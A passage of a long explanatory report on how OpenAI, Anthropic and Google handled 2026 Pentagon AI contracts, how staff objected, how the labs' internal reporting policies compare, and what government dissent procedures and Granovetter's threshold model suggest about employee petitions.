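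OpenAI also stated that the contract referred to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at the time, so a later government could not loosen the contract's limits by changing those rules. The extracts only partly support this. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 2023, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy in general. A lawyer would need the rest of the contract to tell whether later changes to the rules would apply.

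Outside experts disagreed about how much the Monday changes achieved. Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance wording a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not deal with autonomous weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quoted harsher critics, including Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who doubted that the Pentagon would count building files on private citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance." Carson was not a neutral observer, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

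Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept, "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract." Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms. On 3 March she told a critic on X, a member of the public, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." It is not clear whether any ordinary employees saw more of the contract than the public did.

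Records released in September raised another question about what staff had known. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version of the contract. If so, staff would have had reason to question Altman's assurance on 27 February that the government would respect a model's refusals.

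OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson said that the document was an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and later said the document was not final. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. Until somebody releases the signed version, the public cannot tell which account is right. The Intercept may be biased because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contradictory answers came from the government's lawyer.

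The 6 February paper concerned an expansion of the 2025 prototype contract. OpenAI signed the terms for classified networks on 27 February, and the paper does not prove that it had secretly settled that deal three weeks earlier. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refused, which employees weighing the deal would probably have wanted to know.

### Staff criticism and Kalinowski's resignation

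Several OpenAI employees criticised the agreement under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted on the Monday morning that he personally didn't "think this deal was worth it". According to Gold, he later called the internal discussion overwhelming but said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, wanted independent lawyers to analyse the new wording, and then shared legal opinions both for and against the company's interpretation.

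An anonymous employee told Gold that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government in its competition with China but felt that OpenAI had rushed a very important contract. Many also respected Anthropic for refusing. Others were annoyed that outsiders now treated Anthropic as heroic after its years of work with the Pentagon and the defence contractor Palantir. These comments do not show how common each view was among OpenAI's staff.

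Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI since November 2024, announced her resignation on 7 March 2026. In a post quoted in *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026), she wrote that spying on Americans without court oversight, and weapons that could kill without human approval, were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", though she did not oppose using AI for national security. She said her decision was "about principle, not people" and expressed respect for Altman and the team.

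This first post can be read as an objection to both the substance of the deal and the way OpenAI reached it. In her second, she put process first. "[M]y issue is that the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined," she wrote, calling it "a governance concern first and foremost", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal*. The substance still mattered, because she considered these two limits too important to rush.

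She did not say whether she would have accepted the same contract after a longer debate. She resigned five days after OpenAI had strengthened the surveillance terms, so the change either did not go far enough or came too late to keep her. A late correction can fix a clause, but employees have still lost the chance to argue before the company signs. They may also wonder how management will handle the next decision.

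OpenAI defended its Pentagon agreement when Kalinowski resigned over it. A spokesperson said the agreement created "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and that the company would keep discussing the issues with employees and others, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) names only Kalinowski as having left OpenAI over the deal.

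### Anthropic's refusal, as its staff saw it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained his refusal before the deadline. The company supported a great deal of military work, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's uses. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He warned that AI could combine harmless-looking data, such as location and browsing records, into a detailed picture of any American's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose other suppliers.

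The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his position won support from Anthropic's employees and could help the company recruit idealistic engineers. Fortune (2026) suggested that principles might motivate Anthropic's staff unusually strongly, since the company's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Neither report measured opinion inside the company. Still, Anthropic's management had an easier task than OpenAI's because refusing kept the existing limits in place, so executives had no apparent change of position to explain.

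Staff also received an unusually blunt account of the talks. The Decoder reported that Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo calling OpenAI's deal "safety theater". According to a passage quoted by TechYes, he said the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He wrote that this phrase exactly matched the use that most worried Anthropic and that he found the request very suspicious. Employees could therefore see which words were in dispute, although they had only their chief executive's account.

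The memo soon leaked. Fortune (2026) wrote that it had also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", and that even people sympathetic to Anthropic criticised it, since many OpenAI employees had publicly backed Anthropic's limits. Amodei apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views. Axios reported that the memo had jeopardised the negotiations. The Information, which published the memo, had seen signs before the leak that Anthropic was seeking a compromise.

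The clearest case of an insider complicating Anthropic's later talks involved its chief executive, and there is little evidence that researchers did the same. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed an Anthropic researcher's viral warning about AI, but by then 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had already left the company (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Public dissent may make a military customer nervous about a supplier in future, but it doesn't explain why these negotiations failed. Emails that came out in one of Anthropic's lawsuits on 30 June showed Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, arguing over the same two limits (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*).

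### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Management's strongest argument is that voters can remove a government that misuses military power but not a supplier's chief executive, let alone its engineers. Altman argued in his Thursday memo that a private company cannot outrank elected government, according to Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said more aggressively that "we will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, as quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

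Defence officials told Axios they feared that Anthropic might question how the military was using its technology at a critical moment. Anthropic denied that it would. Commanders have good reason to want to know in advance that their tools will work, and a supplier that judged each mission separately could make them useless.

Some of the deal's critics share the worry about corporate power. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making decisions about warfare that ultimately belong to states. She included the design of safeguards among those decisions, so her objection also applies to companies that restrict military use.

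Altman also argued that refusing to sell might make things worse. According to Gold, he told the 3 March meeting that governments should work with labs that enforce safety standards rather than less careful ones. The argument is plausible, since xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. But almost any supplier could make it about almost any contract, so it is more persuasive when the company can show which safeguards its participation has secured.

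The main reply is that staff were asking about OpenAI's terms of sale. Wang wanted lawyers to read a contract, and McLaughlin doubted that the deal was worth making, but neither asked to choose targets. The same was true of the letter "We will not be divided", which urged executives to refuse two kinds of use. A separate letter, from groups representing workers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also asked for transparency about contracts with immigration and border agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). A company decides what it sells and on what conditions, and its employees can reasonably try to influence those decisions.

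OpenAI's management accepted this principle in practice. It insisted on deploying through the cloud, using its own safety stack and keeping its staff involved, all of which limit what the customer can do. Management and employees therefore disagreed about which conditions to set and how strictly to word them.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the military should have wide latitude in choosing suppliers, but that its actions against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). On that view, a supplier can refuse terms and the government can buy elsewhere, but the government may not punish the supplier for its stance.

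The distinction between terms of sale and military operations is less clear than this reply suggests. If a safety system blocks a request during an operation, a condition that OpenAI set months earlier affects what the military can do. Vague terms make this more likely, because somebody has to interpret them under pressure. The policy researcher Sarah Shoker thinks companies keep their usage terms vague to preserve their leaders' flexibility, according to The Decoder. She pointed to OpenAI's promise that its technology would not "direct" autonomous weapons, which might still allow a model to be part of such a weapon.

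Management's other argument is that negotiations need secrecy. A company that tells thousands of employees its minimum terms may effectively be telling the customer and its own competitors, and some military details are classified. Amodei's leaked memo shows the danger. Altman's Thursday memo also leaked, and it told staff what he wanted and where he hoped to draw the line, but OpenAI had a deal the next day. The comparison is weak evidence, because the memos differed greatly in tone and the talks were at different stages, but it suggests that executives can tell staff what they are trying to negotiate without ruining the talks.

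Secrecy is also harder to justify once both sides have signed, although some passages may still be classified and a company may not want its next customer to see every concession. Nolan reported that OpenAI staff and outside analysts proposed a compromise in which independent lawyers would read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. The lawyers could have checked the company's summary without publishing the text. But a review that began only after 27 February could not have resolved Kalinowski's complaint that OpenAI announced the deal before defining its guardrails.

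## Internal reporting channels and what they cover

OpenAI employees who had doubts about the Pentagon deal could ask a question at a meeting, post on X, or use the company's formal reporting channel. Most of its competitors have such a channel too. An employee's chance of getting an investigation, or even a full answer, depends on how the company classifies the concern.

### Following a report through OpenAI

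Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, employees, interns, agents and outside contractors can report a concern. An example would be a team releasing a model without a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. Contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The policy mentions former employees only in its section on the European Union.

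How OpenAI handles the report depends on why the team skipped the test. The company lists noncompliance with the framework as an AI safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. It should therefore investigate if the team knowingly broke the rule, but if the team misread the rule, the report may get only the lighter review given to safety concerns. An engineer outside the team may be unable to tell whether the violation was intentional.

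In a misconduct case, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to find out whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. They discuss the findings with HR and others and take them to "the appropriate manager" to decide the outcome and any discipline. The board's audit committee may hear about serious allegations. Beyond the promised acknowledgement and 30-day update, the engineer should hear as much about the outcome as privacy and legal duties allow.

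OpenAI promises less to someone who raises a safety concern than to someone whose report leads to a formal investigation. Compliance may escalate the concern as far as the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but it sets no deadline and doesn't promise to explain the conclusion. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a formal investigation implies that somebody may have done wrong, which would be unfair to a researcher who made a difficult judgement in good faith. But without a deadline, the engineer with the most serious concern may wait longest for an answer.

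People can report anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line, by voice or in writing. The company says it cannot see metadata that would identify them. Compliance can send questions or suggest a meeting through the line, and the reporter may decline. If reporters give their names, OpenAI shares them only with people who need to know, but only the EU section of its policy promises to ask for their consent first. Technical measures do little to hide a reporter's identity if, for example, only three people knew about a missing test.

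OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers people who report in good faith, help a colleague to report, take part in an investigation or refuse to take part in misconduct. Good faith means a reasonable belief, so employees are protected even if their suspicion turns out to be wrong. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, OpenAI may contact the person who reported 30 to 45 days later to ask how things are going. The follow-up might reveal a sudden demotion, but probably not a poor review or a missed promotion the following year.

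### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic has published its rules for reporting suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that a separate internal policy covers violations of law, company policies and company standards. Outsiders cannot read that policy, so they can compare only part of Anthropic's system with OpenAI's.

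An Anthropic engineer who found that a test required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was missing could report it by name or anonymously. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the original arrangement. Anonymous reports went through a tool from NAVEX to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. If an anonymous report was about that officer, it went to Anthropic's president instead.

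In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic also promised that staff can choose between recipients for their reports, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member. This safeguard is important because the officer approves decisions about models and makes judgement calls on what the RSP means, so an employee who thinks the company has misapplied the policy may well be complaining about the officer's judgement.

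Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, fixing substantiated problems and documenting its findings. It gives the board quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. A substantiated report that involves a material safety risk goes to the board promptly, and the company may also tell the public.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's published policy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected noncompliance with the RSP |
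| Who receives a report | Compliance or the Integrity Line; for misconduct also a manager, HR, Legal or Security | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Report about the person in charge | A conflict check, but no separate route | A board member is among the recipients |
| Type of inquiry | Investigation for misconduct, review for safety concerns | Investigation |
| News for the reporter | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct; no deadline for safety concerns | No deadline that the Future of Life Institute credited |
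| News for the board | At the company's discretion | Quarterly, on all reports |
| Anonymous reporting | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's policy covers more subjects and, at least for misconduct, offers firmer promises to the person making the report. Anthropic's policy does more to ensure that directors hear about reports. An employee who mainly fears being ignored by executives might prefer Anthropic's, although the directors still depend on what the company's staff tell them.

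Anthropic also gives employees an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP. This could help an employee who is unsure and does not want to accuse a colleague.

### What Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral have published

Google DeepMind had no separate public policy on internal reporting when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels for employees and contractors and forbids retaliation. Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff but publishes only a summary, in its code of conduct.

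Meta also told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. Staff would be able to report breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and could choose to do so anonymously. All reports would ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These people should understand the technical questions, but some of them may have made the decision the employee is challenging.

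xAI said that it had a policy but did not make it public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It has also stated publicly that employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The French developer Mistral reports having a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but the institute could not find the policy.

It is not obvious why companies keep these documents private. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. That is a serious concern about what a whistleblower might disclose, but a much weaker reason for hiding the name of the person who receives complaints and how long they have to reply. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer when Transformer asked them,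 for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whether they would publish their policies.

### How outside reviewers rate the policies

AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency:

- Level 0: The company discloses that a policy exists and provides contact details and a general promise not to retaliate.
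- Level 1: Outsiders can read the policy, including who is protected, how investigations work and whether the rights are enforceable.
- Level 2: The company publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were.

These levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show its system working badly. AIWI advises insiders, so it has a clear point of view and probably hears more often from people whose reports went wrong. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company, which he would not name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

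AIWI compared OpenAI's original three-page policy with the EU's whistleblowing directive and principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. It shared the results with OpenAI, which replied that it was already revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new 13-page version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. It is unclear from the timing whether AIWI's advice caused any of the changes.

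Several of the remaining gaps would affect the engineer in the example. OpenAI describes no way to appeal an outcome and no separate route for reporting misconduct by senior leaders. AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. The company has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential, over discussions of a report. If the engineer later sued for retaliation, those discussions might be the best evidence of why managers acted. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may have good practices it hasn't written down.

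The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, rates each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five areas: channels, protections, investigations, governance of the system and AI-specific provisions. The late 2025 scores below come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Full policy public by June 2026 | Score, late 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
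|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for RSP reports | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | No | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | No | Not scored | 0.5 |

These scores are less precise than they look. The Future of Life Institute counts companies' survey answers as well as public documents, and gives zero where it has no information, so Google can outscore OpenAI without publishing a full policy. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the 2026 survey, having skipped the previous year's. Much of that increase may reflect disclosure rather than better protection.

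At least one of OpenAI's marks looks like a mistake. The institute gave the company zero in 2026 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy plainly offers this and earned a ten in 2025. Restoring the ten would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google, so the small differences between the top three companies mean very little.

Companies' survey answers can also describe broader protection than their policies provide. When the institute asked about protection for disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the answer for full protection. But its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies, and its policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

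*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It covered speak-up culture, meaning whether staff feel able to raise problems, under risk culture, one of six parts of risk governance. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 75%.

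These percentages cover much more than employee voice, so they are not ratings of speak-up culture. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. A company that promised to welcome dissent could score well even if its managers punished it, and an excellent internal channel would earn little credit if the company's safety framework did not mention it.

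### Whether anyone reports results

AI companies provide almost no data on the results of their reporting channels, which are the evidence needed to judge whether the channels work. All nine companies in the 2026 index scored zero on measuring effectiveness, on independent certification, and on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after a case. AIWI says that Anthropic once informally shared some information about use of its channel during a review by the research organisation METR. Anthropic could draw regular public figures from its quarterly reports to the board, but it has not committed to publishing any.

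Some companies elsewhere publish annual whistleblowing statistics, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, according to the Future of Life Institute. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on cases. A low number of reports might mean that little goes wrong or that nobody trusts the channel, so it would be more informative to know how many reports led to a change and how many reporters were still employed a year later. At a small company, however, even anonymised figures might let colleagues guess who had complained.

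Staff surveys could help interpret the figures. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. AIWI has collected comments from AI company insiders. One expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. These comments help explain why some people avoid the channels, but they come from a self-selected group, so they can't establish how common such fears are.

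### When the objection is to a lawful contract

An engineer who objects to a lawful military contract will find internal reporting channels harder to use than one who has found a missing test. At OpenAI, the engineer could probably submit a worry about surveillance as an AI safety concern, but Compliance could conclude that the right people had already made a business decision. The chief executive himself made the decision on the Pentagon deal, so a reviewer would have had little reason to pursue the concern further.

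The protection for refusing to take part in misconduct may not help either. It covers an engineer who refuses to falsify a test result, but one who refuses to work on a lawful contract is declining an assignment, which management may treat as a performance problem.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers risks such as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the RSP, so employees could have grounds to report a contract that raised one of these risks. The RSP does not cover domestic surveillance, even though Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms partly over that issue. Employees concerned about it would have to use the general forum, ordinary discussion or the unpublished internal policy.

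Anthropic employees have one way to get disagreement to the directors without alleging a violation. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report explaining why it considers the remaining dangers of its models acceptable, and it asks staff for critical feedback on the draft. That feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that will choose most of the directors. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can therefore make that argument to people with power over management. But the directors usually receive it after the executives have approved the report, and nobody has to reply to the employee.

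The quality of such feedback depends on what staff can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share the full, unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them versions with minimal redactions and guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees. The company says it made the change because it has grown quickly and some of the information is very sensitive. Employees without the full text may be unable to judge whether the missing passages would change their minds.

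When a company has made a written commitment, employees can report a decision as a possible violation instead of only disagreeing with it. Before February 2025, a Google employee who objected to a weapons project could argue that it broke the company's AI principles. Google then removed its pledge on weapons, so the same objection became an opinion about company strategy. Specific public commitments therefore make a reporting channel more usable for staff, but executives who want flexibility have a reason to prefer vague ones.

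Outside reviewers largely overlook this gap. None of the Future of Life Institute's 29 items covers whether someone who disagrees with a lawful project can get a reasoned answer. A company could earn top marks on all of them and still have no formal way to handle the kind of objection that staff raised about the Pentagon deal.

Management has good reasons not to open a case for every disagreement. A company that reopened a contract whenever an employee objected could hardly operate, and customers would not trust it to deliver. Confidential investigation is also a poor way to settle policy questions, because colleagues who hold the opposite view deserve a hearing too. These arguments are more persuasive against giving dissenters a veto than against giving them a prompt written answer.

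### Procedures designed for disagreement

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to challenge foreign policy when they cannot get a full hearing through normal channels. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff acknowledges a message within two working days and normally gives a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but the department does not have to change the policy. The manual forbids reprisals, and complaints about wrongdoing must go through other channels.

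Policy has often stayed the same after diplomats dissented. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, and his colleagues protested against US silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled Blood. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. About 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in January 2017, and his press secretary said they should get with the programme or leave.

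A dissent message can still carry useful information. In July 2021, about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the city could fall soon after American troops left, and it fell the following month. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and replied. The case supports giving dissenters fast, direct access to senior leaders, though it shows that access does not guarantee the right decision. Several dissent messages have also reached the press, which would concern an AI company negotiating a confidential contract.

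The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, goes further in examining the merits of a disagreement. An employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established staff view or management decision on a technical, legal or policy question. Managers then appoint a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, normally including one chosen from names the employee proposes. The panel writes a report, a senior official gives a written decision, and the employee can appeal. Employees can also use the NRC's non-concurrence process to object to a document that is still being approved. Their objections and management's response become part of the record.

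Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the panel procedure in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that key equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but the NRC had to explain its reasoning in detail and later released the file, so outsiders could judge both sides. Employees can still fear speaking up despite the procedure. In a 2018 study of reprisal, the NRC reported that some who had raised differing views believed their careers had suffered.

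An AI company could adapt this procedure fairly easily for a dispute about a safety test, since it employs other experts who could sit on a panel. A dispute about a military contract would be harder because few employees may have the necessary security clearance, and because engineers have no special authority on the moral part of the question. A panel could still check whether the contract matched what executives had told staff. Non-concurrence might be even more useful because it records the objection before the company signs.

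Microsoft appears to have come closest among the large AI companies to giving employees a way to raise concerns about contested projects. Press reports from November 2025 describe a "Trusted Technology Review" option in its internal reporting portal that lets employees report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops and deploys its technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also said it would strengthen its checks on sensitive contracts before signing them. The change came after protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud and after the company decided in September to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

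This route lets an employee question how a customer uses a product without first proving that a colleague broke a rule. The reports do not describe a deadline, an independent panel or a right to a reasoned reply, each of which the NRC or the State Department provides in some form. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many concerns it received through this route or whether any changed a contract.

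## Petitions to a company's own management

A US diplomat can send a dissent message alone, and a single employee can start a review at the nuclear regulator. Most AI company staff have no such procedure for opposing a lawful project, so they try to show management how many colleagues agree with them. They can do this by collecting signatures on an internal petition, but many employees will sign only after others have, because a manager can single out one of five signers more easily than one of five thousand.

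### How one signature depends on another

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled choices like this by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits a person sees in joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was riots, but he also discussed strikes, and he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones. An engineer whose visa depends on the job would probably have a higher threshold for signing a petition than a famous researcher.

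Suppose 100 employees each have a different threshold from 0 to 99, the number of signatures they need to see before they sign. The person with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to sign, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but nobody would be willing to sign second. The petition would end with one name, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

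Granovetter also wrote this as an equation. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Signing stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already signed. The first two rows below are Granovetter's example, and the others are invented variations on it.

| Group of 100 employees | Number who sign |
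|---|---|
| Thresholds run from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead | 1 |
| The same gap exists, but organisers privately persuade one more person to sign at the start | 100 |
| The same gap exists, but organisers promise to release the letter only if 50 people sign | 100 |
| Thresholds run from 0 to 99, but the count is hidden and everyone assumes nobody has signed | 1 |
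| Thresholds run from 0 to 99, then a colleague's dismissal raises each of them by one | 0 |

A visible signature count helps a petition only if many people sign early, since a page showing three names after a week may put others off. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately first. If they promise to publish nothing until they have 50 names, anyone willing to sign alongside 49 others can do so safely, and the remaining employees then see 50 names. But signatories must trust the organisers to keep the list secret until then.

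Anonymity lowers thresholds by making signing less risky. If it halved every threshold in the group with the gap, the two people with a threshold of 2 would need to see only one signature, and everyone would eventually sign. But an anonymous signature probably reassures colleagues less than the name of someone they respect.

Fear of punishment has the opposite effect. As the last row shows, even a small increase in fear can stop a petition entirely if it deters the person who would have signed first. Resignations can do similar damage by removing people who would have signed early.

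Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps. One employee who signs on impulse may be enough to restart the process. Granovetter's main warning still applies to every petition discussed here. He thought it "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", so a short list of names does not prove that most staff are content.

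The model predicts how many people sign a petition, but management may ignore even a very long list of names. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher who said employees had never had very direct leverage. The researcher thought they succeed by pointing out a problem and "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that management gives up.

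### Project Maven, 2018

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 without announcing it, supplying software that helped the Pentagon recognise objects in drone video. In early 2018 details spread on an internal mailing list, and about a week later Kate Conger and Dell Cameron reported the contract for Gizmodo in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

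The petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers answered that once the military had the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks.

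Roughly 4,000 employees signed the petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. On 1 June 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Gizmodo's sources said she described the backlash as terrible for the company. Her remark is the most direct evidence that the protest influenced the decision, although academics and journalists were also criticising Google.

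A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to build weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. It let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019, and Palantir took over the work.

The petitioners did not get everything they wanted. Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it, and Pichai said the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The pledge on weapons was also narrower than the ban the petitioners had requested. Google might have been able to argue that even the 2018 wording allowed a military contract for a general-purpose model such as Gemini, because injury is not the model's principal purpose.

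### The classified contract, 2026

Google removed both pledges in February 2025. In a blog post, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google senior vice president James Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. In the revised principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out particular kinds of product.

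By March 2026 Google was supplying Gemini agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks. In April, The Information reported that the company was also negotiating over classified work. On 27 April more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified workloads. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a reprinted Washington Post report, quotes their main reason, that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

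The objection was practical as well as moral. Classified networks are physically separate from the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask Gemini or what they do with the answers. The Next Web reported that the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third of signers asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. In Granovetter's terms, the senior names may have been especially valuable, since a junior engineer could reasonably feel safer after seeing a vice president sign.

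Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. that same Monday, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Management therefore had hours at most to consider the letter before signing. Some employees had acted before the letter. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and the former researcher who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind* had drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language.

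Many staff did not know the company was so close to a deal. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* calls the announcement a complete surprise to employees. This overstates the surprise for those who had just written to Pichai about the negotiations, though they may not have expected the outcome or its timing. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands and asked staff to trust them.

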